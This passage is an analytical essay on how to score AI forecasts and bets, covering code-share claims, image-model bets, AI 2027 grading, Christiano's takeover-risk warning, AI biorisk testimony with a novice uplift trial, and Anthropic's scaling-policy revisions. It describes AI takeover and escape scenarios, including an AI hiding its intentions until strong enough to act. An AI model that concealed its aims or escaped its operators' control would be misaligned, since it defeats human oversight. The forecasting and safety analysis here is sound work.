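The prediction looks much worse as a claim about all the world's code, though nobody can say exactly how much worse. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15–19% of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub showed traces of AI coding agents in mid-October 2025. That is a share of projects, not of code, and some tools leave no trace. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found 28,154 saved changes by Claude Code when they searched for its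 account name, and 850,157, about 30 times as many, when they also searched for its signature in the descriptions of changes.

Amodei could have avoided most of this by naming a measure and a source. For example, he could have predicted that in September 2025 AI would write at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's main code repositories, as counted by a published method that an outside auditor had checked. He would also have needed a rule for unclear cases, such as lines that other software generates automatically. No human writes those lines, but Anthropic's count doesn't credit them to Claude either.

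Redwood's own forecast has the same problem. Redwood expected a reasonable version of the prediction to come true after 9 to 15 months, a period that ended in June 2026, but we can't tell from "more than 80%" whether it did.

### A three-year bet claimed after three months

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would learn to draw complicated scenes correctly. His post *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best image model five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if three of the five prompts produced at least one image that was right "in every particular". Gwern, the writer on time-lock encryption, would settle any disagreement.

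Three months later, Alexander declared victory in the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, which credits Google's Imagen with three correct scenes. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. In the same post he refused to give an older model, DALL-E 2, credit for a farmer standing in front of a cathedral, because the prompt put the farmer inside it. He was probably sincere, but he graded DALL-E 2 more strictly than Imagen, the model that would have won him the bet.

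The data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to rate each image. The only picture they clearly accepted was the cat in a top hat. They split evenly on whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none of them thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander agreed to wait. Surge tested again in January 2024, and DALL-E 3 passed on two prompts. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters had put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90%.

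On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts on ChatGPT's 4o model, which got all five right. Gwern had to decide whether the ball was red, and agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander now thinks the judges were right to reject the earlier models. Because the bet had a neutral judge and a fixed date, he could not settle it himself. The two bettors could have prevented most of the dispute by agreeing in 2022 on how to judge some near misses, such as a bell on the llama's rump or an orange ball in place of a red one.

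### Winning the bet without settling the argument

Alexander described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality", the ability to combine parts as instructed, but the terms covered only five prompts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, accepts in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander won but denies that the result shows mastery. He points out that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He also asked the same model to draw five characters, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

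Marcus had never accepted the bet as a test, and in June 2022 he had already written that general ability mattered more than particular prompts, so he did not change his standard after the result. Vitor's position is different because he agreed to the five prompts. A better bet would have had a neutral person write fifty similar prompts, publish a hash of them, and reveal them on the deadline. The two sides could also have written down what a win would show about compositionality in general.

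Amodei's prediction was a poor proxy too. In Patel's early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*, he said it had come true "at least at some places" but called it "a very weak criterion", because people had wrongly taken it to mean that companies would need far fewer engineers. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

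Even a figure from audited accounts can fail to test what a bet was meant to settle. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager between two people who defined a crash by companies' revenue, for example Nvidia earning less than $8.5 billion from data centres in a quarter. Anyone can check those figures, but the bettor who doubted a crash thought that if he lost, it would probably be for an unrelated reason, such as fraud at one of the companies.

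### Rodney Brooks marks his own predictions

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they have "held up pretty well" but were a little too optimistic. He has never changed the original wording, so readers can check his verdicts against it.

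In 2025, Rodney Brooks added a grade, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened earlier than he predicted but aren't what people were promised. His main example is Waymo's taxis, which have no driver but can get help from remote staff. Brooks argues reasonably that in 2018 a self-driving taxi meant one that needed no such help. But he added the grade seven years after making his predictions, and it can let him avoid marking one of them wrong.

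In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks also loosens a definition in a way that makes one of his own predictions easier to disprove. He had predicted that fifty large US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, and he now counts services like Waymo's as driverless taxis. He then declares the prediction correct 18 months early, one of seven he settles ahead of time. If the looser definition applies to his whole list, he may have been wrong that no driverless taxi service in a major city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, because Waymo arguably does so already.

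Many of his predictions have the form "no earlier than" a certain year, which only fast progress can disprove. He marks as correct his prediction that no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help before 2028, though he says such a robot is much further away. A range of years, or a probability for each year, would show whether he had predicted a development too early or too late. Someone else should grade the predictions, after the deadline.

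### How much credit for being partly right?

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 the following February. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concludes that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and links to a spreadsheet with every verdict. One clear miss was the prediction that a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025. No model had reached that score even by the end of the year.

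The 65% figure depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred the less flattering method, which counts in its favour, but fixing a rule in April 2025 would have avoided the need to choose after the results were known.

The grade also depends on the forecast's starting point. One of the scenario's creators wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, which arguably made the grade too harsh. Suppose they had expected the speed-up to grow from 1.2 times to 1.5 times, but it grew from 1.0 to 1.2. A grade based on the level reached would show no progress, because the forecast started at 1.2, while a grade based on growth would show 0.2 of the expected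 0.3, or 67%.

Measuring the pace of progress is useful for revising a forecast. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project changed that range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. But every possible result corresponds to some pace, and nobody had said beforehand how slow progress would have to be for the forecast to count as wrong.

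The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions more simply, as hits, partial hits or misses. Of 69 forecasts, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It publishes two success rates, 48% counting only full hits and 57% counting each partial hit as half. A forecaster can avoid many partial hits by splitting a multi-part prediction into separate questions beforehand.

### A bet due at the end of 2027

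*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage that is still open. Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, wins if a panel of judges decides that AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. These stakes favor Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. An early forecast on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%.

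The panel is a strength because neither man has the final word, but the bet's wording could still cause trouble. It requires the existence of "AI systems" that can do the tasks, which seems to let different systems do different ones. But *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a forecast by Marcus that "no single system" would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. If five systems managed eight tasks between them, each man could think he had won. The judges could rule on this now, while neither side knows whom the rulings will help, and publish a few examples of performances that would narrowly pass or fail.

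### Rewriting a warning so that it can be scored

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, began a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but for that case he gave no figure and said only that the risk was exceptionally high.

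A week later, Christiano said in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers didn't slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, presented this rough comparison as an estimate. Wells's subheading, that AI "will probably kill most of us", is stronger than anything he quotes. Christiano had called an AI accident the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can have a probability well below half.

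Christiano was specific for a lecture, and his definition is better than most, but forecasters would still need questions like the following to score him.

| Question | Who decides | What would not count |
|---|---|---|
| By 9 November 2029, will AI systems have kept control of a country's armed forces or essential services for 30 days while its government tried to stop them? | Three judges chosen jointly by Christiano and a sceptic | People using AI to seize power for themselves |
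| By the same date, will a law or agreement have stopped leading developers from training more capable models for at least six months? | Published legal text and outside auditors | One company delaying a release |
| By 16 November 2027, will one AI system outperform leading specialists in at least 45 of 50 computer-based jobs listed in advance? | An independent testing organisation | High scores on public benchmarks |
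| By the end of 2028, will an AI system have trained a more capable successor without human decisions about code, data or experiments? | Evaluators with access to the developer's records | AI writing the code while people choose the experiments |
| By the end of 2028, will an AI system, outside any test, have run for a week on machines its operators didn't control, after they tried to stop it? | A government incident report | Someone running a stolen copy |

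Christiano would give two probabilities for the first question, one assuming the slowdown in the second question doesn't happen and one without that assumption. The coin flip would be void if there were a slowdown. The third question corresponds to his "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year, again assuming no slowdown. If the judges disagreed, the majority would decide. If they lacked the evidence to decide, they would declare the question void and say why.

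The first question is itself a proxy, because under Christiano's definition AI systems could be in charge without anyone having tried to stop them, and the question would then resolve as "no". He might reasonably prefer different wording, but he would have to propose it before the deadline.

### What better wording can't fix

If nobody slows AI development and no takeover occurs by November 2029, that single outcome wouldn't refute Christiano's probability, just as one outcome couldn't refute the olympiad forecasts. It would favour a sceptic who had put the risk at 1% by about 2 to 1, because the sceptic would have given no takeover a 99% chance and Christiano 50%. For the one-year forecasts of 10% and 1%, a year without a takeover would favour the sceptic by only 99 to 90.

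If governments do slow development, nobody will ever score the coin-flip forecast, even if his warning helped persuade them. A takeover, like the catastrophes in the 2100 forecasts, might leave nobody to keep score, so people who predict safety will have the best scores in any archive that survives, whether they understood the risk or were just lucky.

### Earlier indicators

Earlier indicators can supply some of the missing evidence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Outsiders could score that forecast almost a year before Christiano's deadline if they had a definition of "fully", such as the one in the table.

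An indicator is most useful when both sides say in advance how likely it is on their view. Suppose a week-long escape by the end of 2028 is 80% likely on Christiano's view and 40% likely on a sceptic's. An escape would favour Christiano's view by 2 to 1, and no escape would favour the sceptic's by 3 to 1 (60% to 20%). Either result would be at least as informative as three years without a takeover.

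Christiano told his audience that recent events were roughly what "we might expect to see shortly before something really bad" happened. According to Constantin, Christiano cites hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. These results would be stronger evidence if he, or someone who shares his view, had listed them as warning signs beforehand.

Indicators chosen in advance still have limits. A model that trains its successor is very capable, but it may have no inclination to take control. Apollo Research's failed precursor tests show that a plausible early sign may predict little. Developers can also stop publishing the figures that a question depends on. And a year without incidents is reassuring only if the danger would have to emerge gradually, because a system that could hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them might cause no earlier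 incidents.

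## A worked case: claims about AI and biological weapons

Christiano's forecast runs to 2029, but the period covered by an earlier warning about AI has already ended. On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. He explained in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) that some of the steps require expert knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could supply that knowledge, and found that the systems of that time did so only "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that in two to three years, without appropriate guardrails, AI would supply "all the missing pieces", giving far more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

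### What the testimony left open

The statement gives a period, from July 2025 to July 2026, and a starting point, the systems of 2023. It predicts an ability, not an attack. But Amodei didn't put a number on "substantial risk" or say which people would gain the ability and which guardrails would be appropriate. He also didn't name a test or anyone to judge the result.

He had a good reason not to list the missing pieces in public, and he offered senators a private briefing. Anthropic could still have left a sealed list with the committee and published its hash, so that somebody could later check new systems against the list.

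Other versions of the claim appeared almost at once. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him as saying that AI could enable "many more actors" to carry out attacks, in a sentence without the condition about guardrails. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) paraphrases him as saying that AI could help "otherwise unskilled malevolent actors", a phrase that isn't in the written testimony. Someone testing the Reuters version would recruit novices, but someone testing the written version might also recruit trained biologists who lack one particular skill.

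### A forecast that depended on a test score

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether or not AI was involved. They then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which AI had shown a particular ability by early 2026.

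The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how well teams of virologists did, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025.

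The two estimates were consistent before anyone knew about o3. An overall estimate has to be the weighted average of the conditional ones, so a forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI reaches the score can think AI has at most a 20% chance of reaching it (0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%). Once she learns that AI has reached the score, she should raise her estimate to about 1.5%, unless she has also learned something that lowers the risk.

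It isn't clear that people did so, because the institute's summary reports no second survey of the same participants. The nearest evidence is a later panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The panel's median estimate for nearly the same event in 2028 was again 0.3%, although o3 had reached the score months before.

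Some of these people may not have taken part in the first study or heard about o3. Others may have expected safeguards to reduce the risk. In the first study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, but at 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Forecasters may also have decided that the test meant less than they had thought. They could have been sensibly revising their views or quietly dropping an earlier commitment, and researchers would have to ask the same people again and record their reasons to tell which.

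### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct test of the Reuters version was in the summer of 2025, at the start of Amodei's period. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 76 volunteers to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the volunteers attempted five harmless tasks that stood in for stages of making a virus.

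Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted, a public registry, before the volunteers began. They also registered the exact times at which a public random-number service would supply the numbers for assigning volunteers to groups, so nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the groups. They registered the detailed statistical plan only after the trial had started, but before the people analysing the results knew who had used AI.

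They also disclosed two late changes. They replaced the statistical test they had registered because too few people succeeded for it to be suitable. After the trial ended, they cut the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level because volunteers had received too little material to reach it. The group assignments were still hidden from them when they made both changes, so they could hardly have chosen the changes to favour one side. The trial is weaker on independence, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped to fund it and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication.

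The primary outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant, but the interval is wide enough that AI could have more than doubled the success rate.

The secondary outcomes were the success rates on four individual tasks. Among all 153 people, none differed significantly between those with AI and those without. Cell culture came closest, at 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for testing several tasks. A common adjustment for four tests would require a P value below 0.0125.

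In an analysis devised afterwards, the team combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. A modest benefit is therefore quite plausible, and a second trial could register it as the main hypothesis.

### What forecasters had expected

Parry and colleagues collected predictions of the primary outcome before the results were known. The table compares the median predictions with the success rates the trial's planners assumed when they chose its size.

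| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably, but it is strong evidence against the success rates people expected. If 27% of people with AI would finish the tasks, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than one in a million. Without these predictions, the result might look obvious to anyone who has struggled with laboratory work. But the virologists, who know that work best, made the highest forecasts, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

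Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Respondents also predicted how their estimates would change if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. If 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. The small fall after the actual result at least fits that answer, but Parry and colleagues report group medians, which don't show whether each person's estimate moved as much as their earlier answers implied.

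### Why novices did no better with expert-level models

The models in the trial included o3, which had matched expert virologists on a written test, but they gave novices no detectable advantage on the primary outcome. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, while novices often can't. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine.

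These explanations are also reasons not to apply the result to trained biologists, who could catch many of the mistakes. The result also doesn't cover the models of late 2026, because GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks of the trial and developers have since replaced every model the volunteers used. The volunteers didn't have to obtain their own equipment and materials or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

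### Acting before the answer is known

In May 2025, before the trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse and theft, which *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. Its policy required these protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company hadn't yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed the model didn't need them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model was risky, but wasn't claiming to know that it was.

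The decision is therefore poor evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous. The trial, in which volunteers could use Opus 4 among other models, is also poor evidence that the protections were unnecessary, because its result is consistent with a doubling and so doesn't rule out the risk.

By September 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, for making known weapons, and the higher CB-2, for making new ones. Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR noted that most of Anthropic's case rested on the model's failures of judgement in exercises with human participants.

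In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. They were guessing about their own performance, and a control group working without AI would have provided better evidence.

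Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. The 2023 testimony has the same gap. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that, say, a feasibility score of 6 would count as reaching CB-2, outsiders could check the decision. Instead, they have to trust the company's judgement of results it has already seen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the threshold as updated that year.

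### "The warning came true"

People who believe this can point to o3's score and Anthropic's treatment of Opus 5.5. They might also cite CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), which reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

None of this shows that AI can fill in "all the missing pieces". A virology test covers only some of them. Anthropic's choice to treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities was a decision about safeguards as well as a judgement about the model, and the company was assessing a danger that its own chief executive had predicted. The announcement came two months after the three years had ended, although Anthropic had already applied the same safeguards to Claude Fable 5. The scientists already had training, so their case doesn't show that AI widened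 the range of people who could make a weapon.

### "The warning was false"

The lack of an AI-enabled attack wouldn't refute the testimony, because Amodei didn't predict one. The novice trial is a better argument for sceptics. It is strong evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could make large numbers of unskilled people capable, but it tested only the beginning of the forecast period and only one group of people. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, offers weaker support. It found that studies of the danger were at an early stage and often speculative, which was a fair criticism of the evidence but didn't show whether the forecast for 2026 was wrong.

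The condition about guardrails also makes the warning hard to refute. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model and that Fable, the public version, has strong biology safeguards. If the public can't get dangerous help from Fable, Amodei can credit the guardrails, while a sceptic can say there was never much to guard against. Only a test with the safeguards off can distinguish between these explanations.

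It is therefore still unclear whether the written warning is right. The first real test gave little support to the version about unskilled people, and nobody has published a comparable trial of the models available in 2026.

### A rule that could have settled it

To settle the matter, somebody would have had to write a rule like this one in July 2023.

| Open point | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| People | Novices in one trial and trained biologists in another, with a separate verdict for each |
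| Models | The best available on 1 January 2026, with safeguards off |
| Comparison | The same tasks with the internet but no AI |
| Tasks | Harmless stand-ins for every missing piece, chosen by a government laboratory and sealed with a hash |
| "Came true" | At least twice as many people succeed with AI, and the whole 95% interval for the ratio is above 1 |
| "Was false" | The whole interval is below 2 |
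| Undecided | Any other result, or no trial by 25 July 2026 |
| Guardrails | A second test of whether skilled attackers can get the same help from the public version |
| Judge | A panel with no financial ties to AI developers |
| Probability | A number from Amodei in place of "substantial risk" |

The verdict depends on whether the rule uses a ratio or a difference. This rule uses a ratio, and it gives "undecided" for the novice trial because the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the rule had instead required a gain of ten percentage points, like the invented company's promise in the uplift example, the same data would have given "false", because the 95% interval for the difference between the trial's two groups is roughly −10 to 7 points. A ratio fits the testimony better, since Amodei was worried about how many more people could carry out an attack, and going from 5% to 10% would double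 that number. But anyone choosing between the two measures now already knows which verdict each one gives.

Anyone could also have used the rule in 2023 to calculate how large a trial it needed. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI and AI makes no difference, each group needs about 460 people for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate, six times as many as in the actual trial. With easier tasks that 30% of people could finish without AI, about 76 per group would be enough.

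## Scaling policies as promises made in advance

Scaling policies commit a developer in advance to act on a test result. If a model turns out to have capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place or stop developing or releasing the model. A precise rule could have settled what Amodei's warning meant, but it wouldn't have obliged Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

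### What a policy fixes and what it leaves open

For the company that promised extra safeguards if its model answered at least half of 100 laboratory questions correctly, a complete policy would fix the threshold (half), the test (the questions and how to run them), the response (which safeguards, and what stops until they are ready) and who decides. Even then, it might not specify how hard testers must try to bring out the model's full ability, whether the safeguards have to work or only exist, how long a pause lasts, or who can rewrite the policy.

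Real policies are vaguer. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. It doesn't define "significantly", and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company has assessed the risks well enough to go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves.

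### How a promise differs from a forecast

Unlike someone forecasting a hurricane, a company that makes a promise about its own model can change both the rule and the outcome. If the model is heading for 50 correct answers, the company can raise the pass mark to 60, replace the questions or spend less time improving the prompts. It can also train the model to refuse the questions, which may be a real safety measure or just a way to lower the score. Some influence over the outcome is desirable, because a company that wants to avoid a pause has a reason to build its safeguards early.

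A promise is hard to score, because if no model reaches the threshold, nobody learns whether the company would have acted. People can still make forecasts about it. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger predicted that the company's commitments might well force it to pause at some point. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the price was close to 0%.

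### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic has published nine versions of its scaling policy. In the first, it committed to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new releases, if it became able to build models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. It grouped these requirements into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Williams and Freund point out one narrow exception, under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

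Version 2.0, from October 2024, greatly widened this exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The exception no longer required the other developer to be malicious or the catastrophe to be imminent. Anthropic promised that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

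The same version dropped the requirement to specify tests in advance and instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too strict. People raise the same objection to preregistered safety tests. In both cases, one answer is to keep the fixed test as a minimum and let evaluators add to it.

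On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it missed some of its requirements in the first year. One round of tests was three days late, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. A three-day delay hardly matters, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it, but the company responded to both misses by relaxing the requirements. Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

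In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into two. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic also withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

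In the next revision, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its ASL-3 security standard stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its promise to maintain ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Stronger protections, such as security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also replaced the two AI research thresholds with one, set at the higher level. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation.

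Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must explain why the benefits justify the risks, and it can cover models that only its own staff use. Anthropic must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments".

The goals on the Roadmap can be quite precise. One from February, recorded in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of getting round the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report such weaknesses. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It marked the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties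 that ran from April to September. The original wording, deadline and level of confidence are still online, so this goal is better documented than the policy's thresholds, although Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

### The argument over the pause

Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, also argues that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

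Anthropic's statements show why this was a real danger. On 10 February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A company in that position can easily convince itself of the more convenient answer. One solution is to make the consequences milder, and another is to let someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

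Karnofsky also argues that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely. Mowshowitz replies that anyone who would rather not be bound can make the same argument.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but later became more positive. They compare three options Anthropic had if it couldn't provide the safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind, though they had never thought a pause likely. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they think was best.

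They still worry that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk won't alarm the public as much as a pause would, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without publishing anything in return. They add that Anthropic could have made some easy promises regardless of its competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Williams and Freund also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since set itself a goal of producing a policy framework on the pace of AI development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

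Many critics object less to Anthropic's decision to abandon its old policy than to how its staff had described that policy. When someone complained that it wasn't clear when the company would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments, as Ulysses was bound to the mast. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for having promised it. Hubinger says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

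Both sides can cite the text, since Anthropic reserved the right to revise the policy but also wrote "we commit to pause". Nobody can check Habryka's private conversations, but Hubinger's comments were public, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. The company gained trust from that impression, so it can't reasonably blame readers who took the main text more seriously than a footnote.

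### Which changes moved the goalposts

A change to the policy counts as goalpost shifting if it comes after results are in or close, even if Anthropic announces it openly.

| Change | Situation at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Longer test interval, no fixed safety margin (2.0) | Anthropic had just missed both requirements | Minor goalpost shift, disclosed |
| Wider exception for competitors (2.0) | No sign that Anthropic needed it yet | Revision that the changelog leaves out |
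| Insiders excluded from ASL-3 security (2.2) | Eight days before the first ASL-3 model | Goalpost shift, disclosed |
| Pause commitment dropped (3.0) | Anthropic expected it might become a problem | Announced revision, but a broken promise |
| AI R&D-4 threshold removed (3.0) | Two weeks after Anthropic called it hard to rule out | Goalpost shift |
| Radiological and nuclear risks removed (3.0) | No sign that a result was close | Unexplained revision |
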